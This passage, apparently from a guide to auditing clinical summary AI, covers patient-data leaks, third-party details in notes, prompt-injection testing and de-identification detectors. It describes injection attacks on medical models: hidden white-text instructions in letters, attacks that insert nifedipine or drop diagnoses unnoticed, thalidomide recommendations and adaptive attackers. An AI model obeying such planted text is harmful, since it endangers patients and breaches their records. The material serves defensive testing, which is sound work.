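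The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of units, but that check covered only 295 units from five summaries. If all its mistakes ran in one direction at that rate, the true share of invented content would be about 9% or about 15%, rather than the measured 11.79%. The 11.79% isn't a leak rate, because it doesn't separate details that belonged to another patient from details that belonged to nobody. When the researchers regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so an auditor who reads one summary per patient may miss a leak that appears in another version of the same patient's summary.

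Any such rate also depends on how strict the judge is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. They had one model judge the same 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. A hospital comparing two versions of its product has to use the same judge and instructions for both.

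Some invented details look like leaks from another patient's record. Of the 618 errors that remained after Fox and colleagues' strict review, 93 involved an invented name or sex, though many were repeats and the researchers count about 49 distinct errors. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. If the product had picked an ordinary surname, an auditor could easily have mistaken it for another patient's. The products in this test had no patient records to search, so none of the names could have come from the wrong chart.

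When an auditor finds the lithium in Mr Pryce's summary and can't trace it to him, the quickest way to narrow down the cause is to work in this order:

1. Read the prompt that the software sent to the model. If the lithium is there, the model probably copied it, and the auditor can follow the passage back to a chart, an earlier session or the transcript.
2. If it isn't there, search the training data for the exact words, then for the same date or dose in other formats, then for passages with the same meaning.
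3. Search other patients' charts and recent sessions, including those that were not in the training data.
4. Generate the summary many times with the fine-tuned model and with the base model. If both produce the lithium equally often, fine-tuning on the hospital's records is unlikely to be the cause.

If none of this turns up a source, the model probably invented the detail, though it might have come from the base model's training data, which a hospital usually can't search.

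Checking starts with the prompt because text copied from a search result in it can look like memorisation. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a case where a search retrieved a woman's message about her husband's affair and his gonorrhoea, and the model repeated it word for word. Someone reading only the answer couldn't tell whether the text came from the search or from training. Scanning the answer for names would also have missed the message, because it contains none.

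A match in the training data isn't proof of a leak, because in a large archive some matches will be coincidences. With $N$ charts, and a fact that is true of a share $p$ of patients, the expected number of charts that match by chance is

$$N \times p$$

Suppose the hospital has 50,000 charts. If one patient in 200 takes lithium, a search for "takes lithium" finds 250 charts, which doesn't show where the model got that detail. If one in 5,000 stopped lithium after a fall, only ten charts match. Adding the exact day of the year divides the number of charts expected to match by chance by about 365, to 0.03. A match on the drug, the fall and the date is therefore hard to explain by chance, as long as nothing in the prompt hinted at them.

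Nobody knows $p$ for most details, but the hospital can measure how often facts match by coincidence. It searches the training charts for every untraced fact, then repeats the search in an equal number of similar control charts that neither the model nor the product has ever had access to. If 60 of 1,000 untraced facts match a training chart and 52 match a control chart, about eight matches need an explanation other than coincidence, and the auditor should start with the most specific matches. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model drafts a timeline for a woman with unusual clotting results. A suggestion to check for a clot in the lung would be ordinary medical reasoning, but a rare sequence of tests and drugs might be one earlier patient's history.

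### A test with two similar patients

Testers often can't tell from real summaries where a leak came from, because the same chart may be in the training data, the search index and earlier sessions. They can distinguish these sources by inventing two patients and controlling where the second patient's information is stored.

Patient A is Ruth Calloway, 71, who has come about a sore knee. Patient B is Ruth Galloway, 72. The tester gives B several facts that are true of nobody else in the system, such as a fall on a randomly chosen date and an allergic reaction to a particular drug in a particular town. These must be facts a clinician would want in a summary, because a model may leave out strange or trivial ones, which would make a leaky product look safe. The tester also writes a second list of similar facts and doesn't put them in any record. If any of those appear in A's summary, the model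 is guessing, and the number that appear shows how often it guesses correctly.

The tester then puts B's facts in one place at a time and asks for a summary of A's visit:

- **Training set:** the tester trains two models in the same way, one with B's notes and one without, and gives both the same request.
- **Search index:** B's chart is in the records system but not in the training data.
- **Previous session:** the product summarises B just before A, once from the same clinician's account and once from a different one. The caches have to be set up as they will be in daily use. Aroua and colleagues note that servers can keep a model's stored computations from earlier conversations in memory, and that these can expose whole consultations.
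- **Misfiled page:** one page of B's notes is in A's chart.
- **A's own conversation:** A tells the doctor about her cousin Ruth.

If B's facts appear in A's summary, the tester repeats the request with the search switched off, so that the model receives only the transcript of A's visit. The tester then turns the search back on and repeats the request in a new session with empty caches. The table shows the expected result for each location and what the prompt log should contain.

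| Where B's facts are | Search switched off | New session, empty caches | Prompt log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Still leaks | Still leaks | B's facts are absent |
| Search index | Stops | Still leaks | Present, from B's chart |
| Previous session | Still leaks | Stops | Present only if the software carried over earlier text |
| Misfiled page | Stops | Still leaks | Present, from A's chart |
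| A's own conversation | Still leaks | Still leaks | Present, from the transcript |

No two rows are the same, so a tester who sees a repeatable leak in the finished product can use the pattern of results to identify its cause. Some faults will make the pattern less clear. For example, if the software caches search results, the leak may stop both when the search is off and when the caches are empty. A memorised fact may also appear in only a few of many attempts, so "stops" has to mean that the leak appears clearly less often over repeated summaries, not that it is missing from one.

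Suppose the tester makes 100 such pairs of patients and requests one summary of each patient A. B's facts appear in 22 summaries when B's chart is in the search index, in 64 when a page is misfiled, in 41 when A mentions B, and in none of the others. When the tester gives the patients in each pair completely different names, the 22 falls to 1, so the search must have been matching charts by name. Searching by record number should fix that fault, but it won't catch misfiled pages, because the system lists them under A's record number. To catch them, the software has to check that the name and date of birth printed on each page exactly match the patient's, since "Galloway" in Ruth Calloway's chart looks like a typing error.

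The zero for the training set is the weakest of these results because each pair tested the model only once, and the model might reveal a fact only once in thousands of attempts. The extraction tests measure that risk much better.

### Relatives and friends mentioned in the consultation

When a patient talks about someone else, the model receives that person's information even if the software works correctly. Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, tested whether models leave this information out of their notes. They took ten scripted or role-played consultations and used a language model to add a private fact about someone the patient knew. Combining the ten consultations with six kinds of relationship, from child to co-worker, and seven topics, from mental illness to political views, gave 420 transcripts. None of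 the added facts was relevant to the visit, so a good note would omit them all.

Six models available in late 2024 then wrote notes from the transcripts, with and without an instruction to include only information relevant to the patient's care. The researchers asked for some of the notes in the standard SOAP format, which divides a note into subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The table shows the share of SOAP notes in which an automated detector found third-party information. In the two columns headed "edit", the model wrote a note without the privacy instruction, then revised it in a separate step. The last column shows how often the model answered "no" when asked whether a clinician may share that kind of information through the patient's record.

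| Model | No privacy instruction | Privacy instruction | Edit "to preserve privacy" | Edit to keep only what is relevant to care | Judged sharing improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 13% | 33% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 9% | 20% | 6% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 28% | 21% | 19% | 2% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 24% | 18% | 22% | 3% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 7% | 12% | 3% | 98% |
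| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 7% | 18% | 3% | 100% |

When no format was required, leak rates ranged from 7% to 36% without the privacy instruction and from 2% to 33% with it. The instruction lowered the rate for every model, but Mixtral 8×22B's rate fell only from 36% to 33%. Leaks that gave the person's name or relationship to the patient were less common, appearing in 5% to 18% of SOAP notes without the instruction and in 0% to 11% with it.

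The SOAP format reduced leaks in some models but increased them in both Claude models. Chim and colleagues suspect that those models leaked more because they were trying to fill the subjective section, which normally holds family and social history. Health and lifestyle details leaked most often and sexual matters least. The combination of person and topic that leaked most was the mental health of the patient's child.

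Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated sharing third-party information as improper every time, yet 20% of the SOAP notes it wrote without a privacy instruction contained such information. In the main tests, at most about 1% of any model's notes included both a private fact and a remark that it didn't belong there. One such note recorded a friend's anxiety and added that it was "not directly relevant to clinical care".

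The "no" answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because "no" was the expected answer to every question. A model that objected to all sharing would score 100% even if it couldn't tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one. The answers do show that a hospital has to test a model by reading the notes rather than by asking it about privacy rules.

The wording of the separate edit made a large difference. Models asked to preserve privacy tended to make details vaguer, for example by changing "his mother" to "a family member", while models asked for only information relevant to the patient's care usually deleted the whole passage. But the edit also removed medical content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes covered 79% of the facts in the reference notes with the one-step privacy instruction and 69% after the separate edit. For Mixtral 8×7B, coverage fell from 63% to 48%. The reference notes are imperfect,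 since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 45 notes it checked from the same collection. Still, a hospital that adds such an edit has to check whether it also removes medical facts.

Chim and colleagues also tried letting the models put miscellaneous material in a section called "Other", which software then deleted. Combined with the privacy instruction, this reduced leaks to between 6% and 14%, with little effect on the quality of the notes. It helped the Mixtral models most and did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

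The true leak rates may be higher than those in the table. A reviewer confirmed 86 of 100 detected leaks. The researchers also had 100 cases reviewed where the detector had found no leak, and they report a recall of 84%. If that means 16 of those 100 cases contained a leak, a measured rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 30%. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the main findings held when the researchers changed the detector's threshold. However, all 420 transcripts come from only ten consultations, and real conversations are messier.

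Newer models have replaced all six, and nobody seems to have published the same test on them. The closest newer evidence is from *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests models that operate a computer for a user. It shows Claude Opus 4.7 completing two office tasks without revealing private information that other models had leaked. Two selected examples can't establish a rate, and neither involves a medical note. A hospital would have to test its own model anyway, because fine-tuning on clinicians' notes also teaches a model how much those clinicians write about relatives. The hospital can start with the same transcripts, since Chim and colleagues have released their data.

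### When another person's information belongs in the record

Chim and colleagues made every planted fact irrelevant, which avoided the hardest judgement, deciding what information about other people belongs in a summary. In real consultations, such information is often part of good care. A parent's diabetes raises the patient's own risk, so a summary that omits it may be worse, but there is no need to include the parent's name, blood sugar results or depression.

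The researchers use a theory called contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people expect in that setting. Those expectations depend on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. Doctors ask patients about family history, so a patient who tells her doctor about her mother's diabetes is sharing it in an expected way. If the software instead takes the diagnosis from the mother's own chart and adds it to the daughter's summary, the sentence may be identical, but the mother never agreed to that use of her records. An auditor who looks only at the wording would pass both summaries, so the audit has to record each fact's source as well as its content.

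Relevance also depends on the reason for the visit. If Mr Pryce has come about a sore knee, his aunt's lithium doesn't belong in the summary. If he has come about severe mood swings, a family history of bipolar disorder may affect the diagnosis, and the summary can mention it without giving Agnes's name or the date of her fall. Chim and colleagues point out that psychiatrists routinely record a parent's mental illness and that paediatricians may need to describe a carer's circumstances, so a hospital can't use one rule for every department.

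A mother and her newborn share even more. The mother's blood group, her infections and the drugs she took late in pregnancy can all affect the baby's treatment in the first days, so they belong in the baby's notes, but an abortion ten years earlier usually doesn't. The two charts may also share a surname, an address and an admission date, which makes the two-patient test harder. The hospital should include such pairs in the test and plant some facts in the mother's chart that belong in the baby's summary and others that don't. It also has to consider who will read the baby's record later, since the other parent may have a right to see it and it may contain things the mother hasn't told them.

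An organ recipient's doctors need the donor's blood group, tissue type and relevant infections, but the recipient's summary seldom needs the donor's name. Even an anonymous result can identify a living donor, particularly a relative. Writing that the patient's brother couldn't donate because of a positive hepatitis test reveals his infection to anyone who reads the chart. It may be enough to write that the brother was not a suitable donor.

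In all these cases, a fact that belongs in the record can still be attributed to the wrong person. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's, which could change an estimate of the patient's inherited risk. All 18 findings in that group came from one consultation and one product, so they show that the error happens but not how often. If a model records a donor's infection as the recipient's, the recipient might get the wrong treatment. The auditor should therefore treat "the brother has hepatitis" and "the patient has hepatitis" as different facts, even when both come from the same line of the transcript.

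*Capable but Careless* uses a scoring method that suits these cases. Each scenario has one list of facts the model must share and another of facts it must not. A hospital can ask clinicians from each department to write both lists for a set of test consultations before anyone sees the model's output, with a third list for facts they can't agree on. Scoring only the forbidden facts would reward a model that deletes every mention of a relative, even though it would leave out the mother's diabetes, the newborn's exposure to lithium and the donor's infection.

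## Prompt-injection tests

An audit of ordinary summaries will miss faults that appear only when somebody plants hostile text in the input. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for the summary software to leave out the patient's kidney tumour. The clinician can't see the instruction, and a summary without the tumour looks normal. An injection test measures how often the product follows planted instructions and what happens when it does.

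### How text in a chart becomes an instruction

*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) attributes indirect injection to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data, which reach the model together. Markers can label each part, but nothing guarantees that the model will respect them. It learned to do so from examples, which is also how it learned to do what a prompt asks.

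The boundary is harder to find in clinical writing because charts are full of genuine instructions. "Stop lithium and repeat the blood test in two weeks" is meant for a colleague or the patient, so the summary should report it. The hidden line in the referral letter is also a command in ordinary English, but it is meant for the software.

An attacker may not need an account on the hospital's system to inject a prompt, because patients fill in forms and bring letters, and other clinics send reports. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals also receive scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on disc, and that an image can carry text too faint or small for a person to notice.

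The attacker's goal determines what the tester has to look for.

| Goal | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of other records | The summary lists another patient's drugs | A fact planted in the other patient's record appears in the output |
| A changed finding | The tumour disappears | The clean version of the case gets the finding right, and the injected version gets it wrong in the way the attacker wanted |
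| An unwanted action | The software orders a drug or sends a message | The log shows that the model requested the action, with a separate count of how often the software carried it out |
| Replaced text | A false notice takes the place of the summary | The attacker's text appears as the summary's own words and not as a quotation from the letter |

### Clean and injected versions of the same case

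The tester writes a set of invented cases and makes two versions of each, identical except for the planted text. The tester tries each attack once in the user's message and once in a document, because a model may resist it in one place and not the other. Before anyone sees an output, the tester writes down what will count as success for each case.

A clean version of each test input, without the injection, shows what the model gets wrong without any attack. Clusmann and colleagues asked four models, all now old, to describe images that showed cancers. Reka Core missed 41% of the lesions in clean images and 92% in injected ones. The attack added 51 percentage points, but a tester with only the injected images would have attributed all the misses to it.

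The clean version also reveals attacks that nobody would notice from the output alone. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid instructions in 50 discharge letters and gave them to Gemma-3-27B. One attack was meant to get a particular blood-pressure drug, nifedipine, into the model's recommendations. In its stealthier form, it succeeded in all 50 answers, and an LLM judge that saw only the answers flagged none of them. The success was obvious only because no answer to a clean letter had recommended nifedipine. When the attack told the model to leave out diseases, the judge flagged at most 2 of 50 answers, and two physicians who read a sample flagged almost none. (The researchers also looked for signs of the attack in the model's internal state, which is a job for a detector.)

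The base model is the second control. Suppose it omits the tumour in 3% of clean cases and 15% of injected ones, while the fine-tuned model omits it in 5% and 31%. The attack raises the omission rate by 12 percentage points before fine-tuning and 26 after, so fine-tuning has increased the attack's effect by 14 points. This comparison requires the same cases and prompt for both models, and several runs of each case because summaries can vary between runs.

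*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models on 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice. Each model ran each scenario three times with an injection and three times without. The injected text recommended an unsafe treatment, in some cases by citing invented research. The models recommended that treatment in 102 of 108 injected conversations (94.4%) and 4 of 108 clean ones. Two turns later, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 injected conversations.

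The researchers then tried one scenario, thalidomide in pregnancy, on three leading models of October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five, so the weakness wasn't limited to cheap models. But five runs of one scenario are too few to establish how often any of these models fails.

The 94.4% figure doesn't predict how often a summary model will obey a line hidden in a chart. The researchers added the hostile text to the patient's message, as a malicious browser extension might, and a model is supposed to do what the user's message asks. The chatbots were also meant to recommend treatments, while a summary model mostly reports what others have decided.

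### A failed attack can still damage the summary

A model that doesn't obey an injected instruction may have correctly treated it as part of the document, or dropped it along with the text around it. Most tests score both as a failed attack. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues built *SecFid*, a set of 1,168 cases that distinguish the two. Their paper, *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), found that models often obey fewer injections because they suppress more text, and that two defences with the same attack success rate can differ sharply in how much they suppress.

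A product could block every injection by ignoring everything phrased as a command, but it could then leave a genuine instruction, such as "stop lithium", out of a medical summary. The test should therefore include letters with genuine clinical instructions and no attack, and count how many of those instructions reach the summary, so that such a product fails.

### When attack success and clinical harm diverge

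Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, introduced a medical benchmark for prompt injection. Of its 9,697 cases, 8,471 are harmless or borderline questions that show how a model behaves without an attack, and the other 1,226 are attacks (644 direct and 582 indirect). They tested each of 13 models on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks that they had set aside.

An LLM judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in an answer rated 2 (moderately misleading) or higher. Its clinical harm event rate counts only answers rated 3 or 4, which could cause serious harm.

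The success and serious harm rates were close for direct attacks but far apart for indirect ones. With no added defence, indirect attacks on Qwen-2.5-32B succeeded in 38 answers (59.4%), but only one answer (1.6%) was seriously harmful. Lee, Jang and Choi explain that direct attacks tend to demand a specific dose or triage decision, which is dangerous if wrong. Indirect attacks more often distorted how an answer framed or cited the evidence.

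A defence can also move the two rates in opposite directions. A filter on the user's message cut serious harm in Qwen-2.5-32B from 46 to 36 of the 67 direct attacks, but the number with at least moderate harm rose from 53 to 56. A hospital that looked only at attack success would therefore have rejected the filter, even though it may have prevented ten dangerous answers.

Neither rate measures whether the model obeyed the attacker. In a later check on GPT-5.5, the judge classed 81.2% of answers to indirect attacks as refusals, and the attack success rate was 40.6%, so at least 14 of the 64 answers counted as both refusals and successful attacks. A refusal can harm a patient who needs an answer, but it doesn't mean the attacker controlled the model.

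### Did the medical models do worse?

Six of the 13 models had extra medical training, and they appear much more vulnerable than the other seven. But the judge often failed to return a usable verdict, and the researchers counted every such failure as serious harm. The table pools each group's published results from tests with no added defence, and shows the serious harm rate with and without those failures.

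| | 7 general models | 6 medical models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks: moderate or serious harm | 84% | 94% |
| Direct attacks: serious harm | 72% | 89% |
| Direct attacks: serious harm, usable verdicts only | 63% | 65% |
| Indirect attacks: moderate or serious harm | 61% | 73% |
| Indirect attacks: serious harm | 15% | 43% |
| Indirect attacks: serious harm, usable verdicts only | 14% | 35% |

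For direct attacks, almost the whole gap in serious harm between the medical and general models comes from counting the judge's failures as serious harm. The judge gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the medical models' answers and 24% of the general models'. The worst case is Meditron-7B, with a reported serious harm rate of 98.5%, or 66 of 67 attacks. The published figures imply that the judge returned a usable verdict on only eight of its answers, rated seven of those as serious harm, and failed on the other 59. Counting failures as harm is cautious when deciding whether to release one product, but it distorts comparisons between models when the judge fails more often on some than on others.

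A large gap remains for indirect attacks, though it varies by model. Among answers with usable verdicts, 35 of 64 from Meditron-7B showed serious harm, compared with only 2 of 49 from the larger MedGemma model. The benchmark didn't include the base models of the six medical models, so it can't show whether medical training caused the difference.

The choice of judge affects the measured rate of harm even more than the missing verdicts do. On direct attacks, the rate of serious harm was 50% to 88%, depending on the model, based on the main judge's usable verdicts. It was 0% to 38% with a smaller judge from the same family, and no more than 2% with a third judge. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed well with each other, but Lee, Jang and Choi note that this doesn't calibrate the automated judge. A hospital that uses an LLM judge should have clinicians score a sample of the same answers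 and check that the judge's scores agree with theirs.

The benchmark doesn't cover two things, which the hospital would have to test itself. The first is how often the search would fetch a hostile document, since every indirect case assumes that it already has. The second is whether an injection could lead to the disclosure of another patient's record, since the benchmark's five types of harm are all clinical errors, such as a wrong dose or invented evidence.

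### What a safer product stops

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested disclosure and three other goals in a working application that writes medical reports from invented patient records. In the original design, one model had access to all the data and tools, and the software built the model's prompts from data that a user could alter. The software also used the same conversation for different users' requests, so an injection could retrieve another patient's report.

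The new design divides the work between several models, gives each only the data and tools it needs, and starts a fresh conversation for every call. The hospital's server builds the prompts, a filter screens incoming text, and the software allows only listed actions.

Kearns ran 500 attacks across five small commercial models. An attack succeeded if it moved the output away from the attack-free report in the direction the attacker wanted. In 100 of the attacks, a user altered the request on its way to the server. These succeeded 59% of the time against the original design, and the new design removed that entry point. The other 400 were 200 attacks, each run against both designs. The success rate fell from 31% with the original design to 10% with the new one for text hidden in search results, and from 42% to 25% for text in the clinical notes.

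| Attacker's goal | Attacks on each design | Successes, original design | Successes, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 finding, through search results | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the Covid-19 finding, through clinical notes | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Disclose records or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Trigger an unwanted action | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's text | 25 | 10 | 0 |

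The new design nearly eliminated attacks that needed something outside the task, such as another patient's record or a forbidden tool. Disclosures of patient records fell from seven to none. In six of the seven unwanted actions the design prevented, the model still tried to follow the injected instruction, but the software's permissions blocked it.

An attack that changes the diagnosis needs no extra access, because stating a diagnosis is part of writing the report. These attacks made up 32 of the 35 that still succeeded. The most persistent ones were worded to sound like they came from a clinical authority, such as a false note claiming that a radiologist had already corrected the result. Kearns suggests that results from other tools, such as the Covid-19 probability from an image classifier, should bypass the language model and go directly into the report. That would help with numbers and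 test results, but not with a summary of a conversation, because no other tool produces a value to insert.

The absence of successful attacks on patient records is encouraging but imprecise. Even if all 70 disclosure attacks had aimed at patient records, a true success rate of 4% would produce no successes about one time in 17. The same attacks ran on all five models, so the results are less informative than results from 70 different attacks. Kearns scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced each, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. The original design was unusually insecure, so a hospital starting from a better one should expect a smaller improvement.

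### Does fine-tuning lower resistance?

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of how fine-tuning affects resistance to prompt injection. It tested seven models before and after fine-tuning on cyber-security material. Their scores fell from between 0.80 and 0.95 to between 0.15 and 0.40, where 1 means fully secure. The training data was deliberately close to malicious, so the result may have little relevance to models fine-tuned on clinical notes.

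*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests more relevant models but uses a different attack. It compares two medical models with the general models they were built from, using conversations designed to elicit unethical medical answers. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, describes fine-tuning as removing safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *DataShield* (2026) offers a possible reason, having found that models fine-tuned on harmless data could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply.

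The effect of fine-tuning on a model's resistance to attack depends on the data. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2026) investigates which features of a dataset make a model easier to attack. In the 2025 version, legal and cyber-security data raised attack success, while scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. A hospital therefore can't assume that resistance is unchanged because a benchmark score is.

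Refusing harmful requests and ignoring planted instructions are also different skills. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that safety training raised the model's rate of safe responses by 26 percentage points on average, but raised its score on a prompt-injection test only from 54.6% to 56.6%. A fall in either score may likewise be weak evidence of a fall in the other.

Some fine-tuning may make a model more resistant to prompt injection. If a model has never learned to follow instructions and its developers train it on a single task, it may treat everything in the input as data. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this idea on models they had trained to summarise product reviews. Automatically evolved attacks succeeded 10% to 25% of the time against three such models, and every time against a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had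 learned to follow instructions.

The study also reports that better summarisers were easier to hijack. The evidence is thin because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries used for scoring, which favours GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study has no results from before fine-tuning, so it compares models fine-tuned from different starting points but doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed.

Developers can also fine-tune a model to resist prompt injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) trains models to prefer answers that ignore instructions planted in data. For Qwen3.6-27B, this training cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to 6.4% on one test and from 26.7% to 2.2% on a test of tool use. Its success rate on ordinary tool tasks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

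No published study seems to have tested a model's resistance to prompt injection before and after fine-tuning on clinical notes. The evidence from other fine-tuned models is strong enough that a hospital shouldn't assume its model is still as resistant as the base model, but too mixed to predict how much resistance will change, or even whether it will rise or fall. The hospital should do any defensive training before the final tests, because further fine-tuning could change the results again.

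### Attackers who adapt

All the attack success rates above, except those of Suri and McCrae, come from attacks written in advance. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else. As with repeated extraction attempts, the chance of at least one success grows with each try. If each new wording has an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 works is about 98%, even though the same product would be rated 98% secure in a fixed test. Real attempts aren't independent, since many wordings may fail for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed sooner than this calculation suggests.

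An average success rate over a fixed set of attacks also hides the attacks that always work. In Kearns's study, 25% of the attacks through clinical notes succeeded against the new design, but two of the 20 scenarios succeeded against every model. An attacker who found either one would keep using it. Finding one requires some feedback. A stranger who posts a letter to the hospital may never get any, but a patient who can read the finished summary online does, as does anyone who can practise on the same product elsewhere.

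Defences can also overfit to the attacks used to test them. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that a small model fine-tuned on known injections did well on those and much worse on new styles. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested two methods of defensive training, including a forerunner of Meta-SecAlign, and found them weaker and more harmful to the model's usefulness than their developers had reported. The defences did even worse against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against injections.

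Defenders have responded by training models against an adaptive attacker. For each training example, *SecPO* (2026) searches through 240 attempts for the injection that works best against the current model, then trains the model to resist it. This should close gaps left by training on a fixed set of injections, though an attacker can still use search methods that the training didn't.

Defensive training can make a model less useful. *RAISED* (2026) found that training one model for longer with an existing method lowered attack success further but badly damaged its general abilities. In two other model families, the extra training made the models less useful without making them much safer. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that after a model with defensive training read untrusted text, it became much less useful later in the conversation. In one case, it ignored a request about chocolate chip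 cookies and gave a recipe for pad thai, because an earlier question had been about Thai food. A clinician who asks follow-up questions about a summary could have the same problem, so the hospital should test whole conversations as well as single requests.

For its own test, the hospital can give a skilled tester a fixed number of attempts, such as 500 per goal, and let them see the output after each one. The tester develops attacks on one set of invented patients and then runs the best ones on a second set, so that an attack that happens to work on one chart doesn't count as a general weakness. The hospital should report the number of attempts allowed, what the tester could see and how success rose with the number of attempts. Even if the tester finds nothing in 500 attempts, someone with more time or access to the model's parameters might still find a working attack, so the hospital also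 has to limit which records a successful injection could reach and which actions it could trigger.

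## Automated detectors for leaks and unusual behaviour

A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year can't afford to have someone check every one for another patient's details or signs of prompt injection. It can run automated detectors on all of them and have people read only the summaries that the detectors flag. Testers can use the same detectors before release to sort thousands of outputs.

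Two figures describe a detector's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Researchers who study identifiers usually call sensitivity "recall" and report precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of specificity.

### Patterns and name recognisers

The simplest detector is a list of patterns, such as two digits, a slash, two more digits, another slash and four digits for a date. Patterns find phone numbers and dates in standard formats, but they can't find names, which have no fixed format. A name recogniser is a model trained on annotated text that uses the surrounding words to label people, places and other identifiers. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if its prompt lists what to look for.

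In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) compared all three methods on intensive-care nursing notes with realistic invented identifiers. Palacios and colleagues also tested several kinds of detector on their notes about children with cancer.

| Detector | Notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Nursing | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Clinical name recogniser | Nursing | 87.0% | 58.3% |
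| Language model run locally | Nursing | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Recogniser and language model together | Nursing | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| Patterns | Children's cancer | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| General name recogniser and patterns | Children's cancer | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed, a recogniser built for personal data | Children's cancer | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Children's cancer | 96.0% | 88.3% |

Patterns probably did better on the cancer notes because 72% of the identifiers there were dates. The general recogniser had low precision because it often labelled drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names.

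Two detectors together find more identifiers than either alone, but fewer than their separate scores suggest. Of the recogniser and the language model, one missed 13% of identifiers and the other 4.4%. If those misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 0.6%. They missed 1.3%, because some identifiers are hard for both. Burkin measured these figures on the notes used to tune the tool. On notes not used for tuning, the full combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers.

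A detector's overall recall can hide poor recall in some categories. Stanford's TiDE found every medical record number in the cancer notes but only 48% of phone numbers and 16% of other identifying codes. In *SHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of 1,381 clinical notes, the best language models averaged 90% recall across categories, but no model found more than 66% of locations.

Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar notes. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, trained a small model on notes from Antwerp University Hospital to find identifying text. It found 98.9% of this text in other notes from that hospital, about as much as two human annotators (98.8% and 98.5%), but only 87.0% in notes from a Belgian general practice. A hospital therefore has to measure a detector's accuracy on its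 own summaries, which may look quite different from the notes the developer used for testing.

Finding identifiers is also only the first step in finding leaks, because a correct summary of Colin Pryce's visit contains his name, age and appointment dates. The software has to compare each identifier with his record and the staff list, and flag any that match neither. This could catch the date in "stopped lithium after a fall on 14 March", but it would miss "used to take lithium", which contains no identifier.

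The software can also search each summary for the names of all the hospital's other patients. That search misses nicknames, which greatly lowered recall in *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, a study that matched reports against names in structured records. The search also raises false alarms, because looking for a patient called May will match every summary that mentions the month. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows that language models can also miss names that double as ordinary words, places or dates.

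### Whose names the detectors miss

Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, measured how much recall depends on where a patient's name and address come from. They filled English-language discharge summaries with identifiers typical of the United States or of speakers of five other languages. They tested BERT, ClinicalBERT and Llama 8B after training on 1,000 summaries with US identifiers, Llama 70B with only a prompt, and a publicly downloadable recogniser.

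| Detector | US English | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99% | 87% | 84% | 97% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama 8B | 97% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 90% | 78% |
| Llama 70B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Public recogniser | 94% | 94% | 84% | 92% | 90% | 93% |

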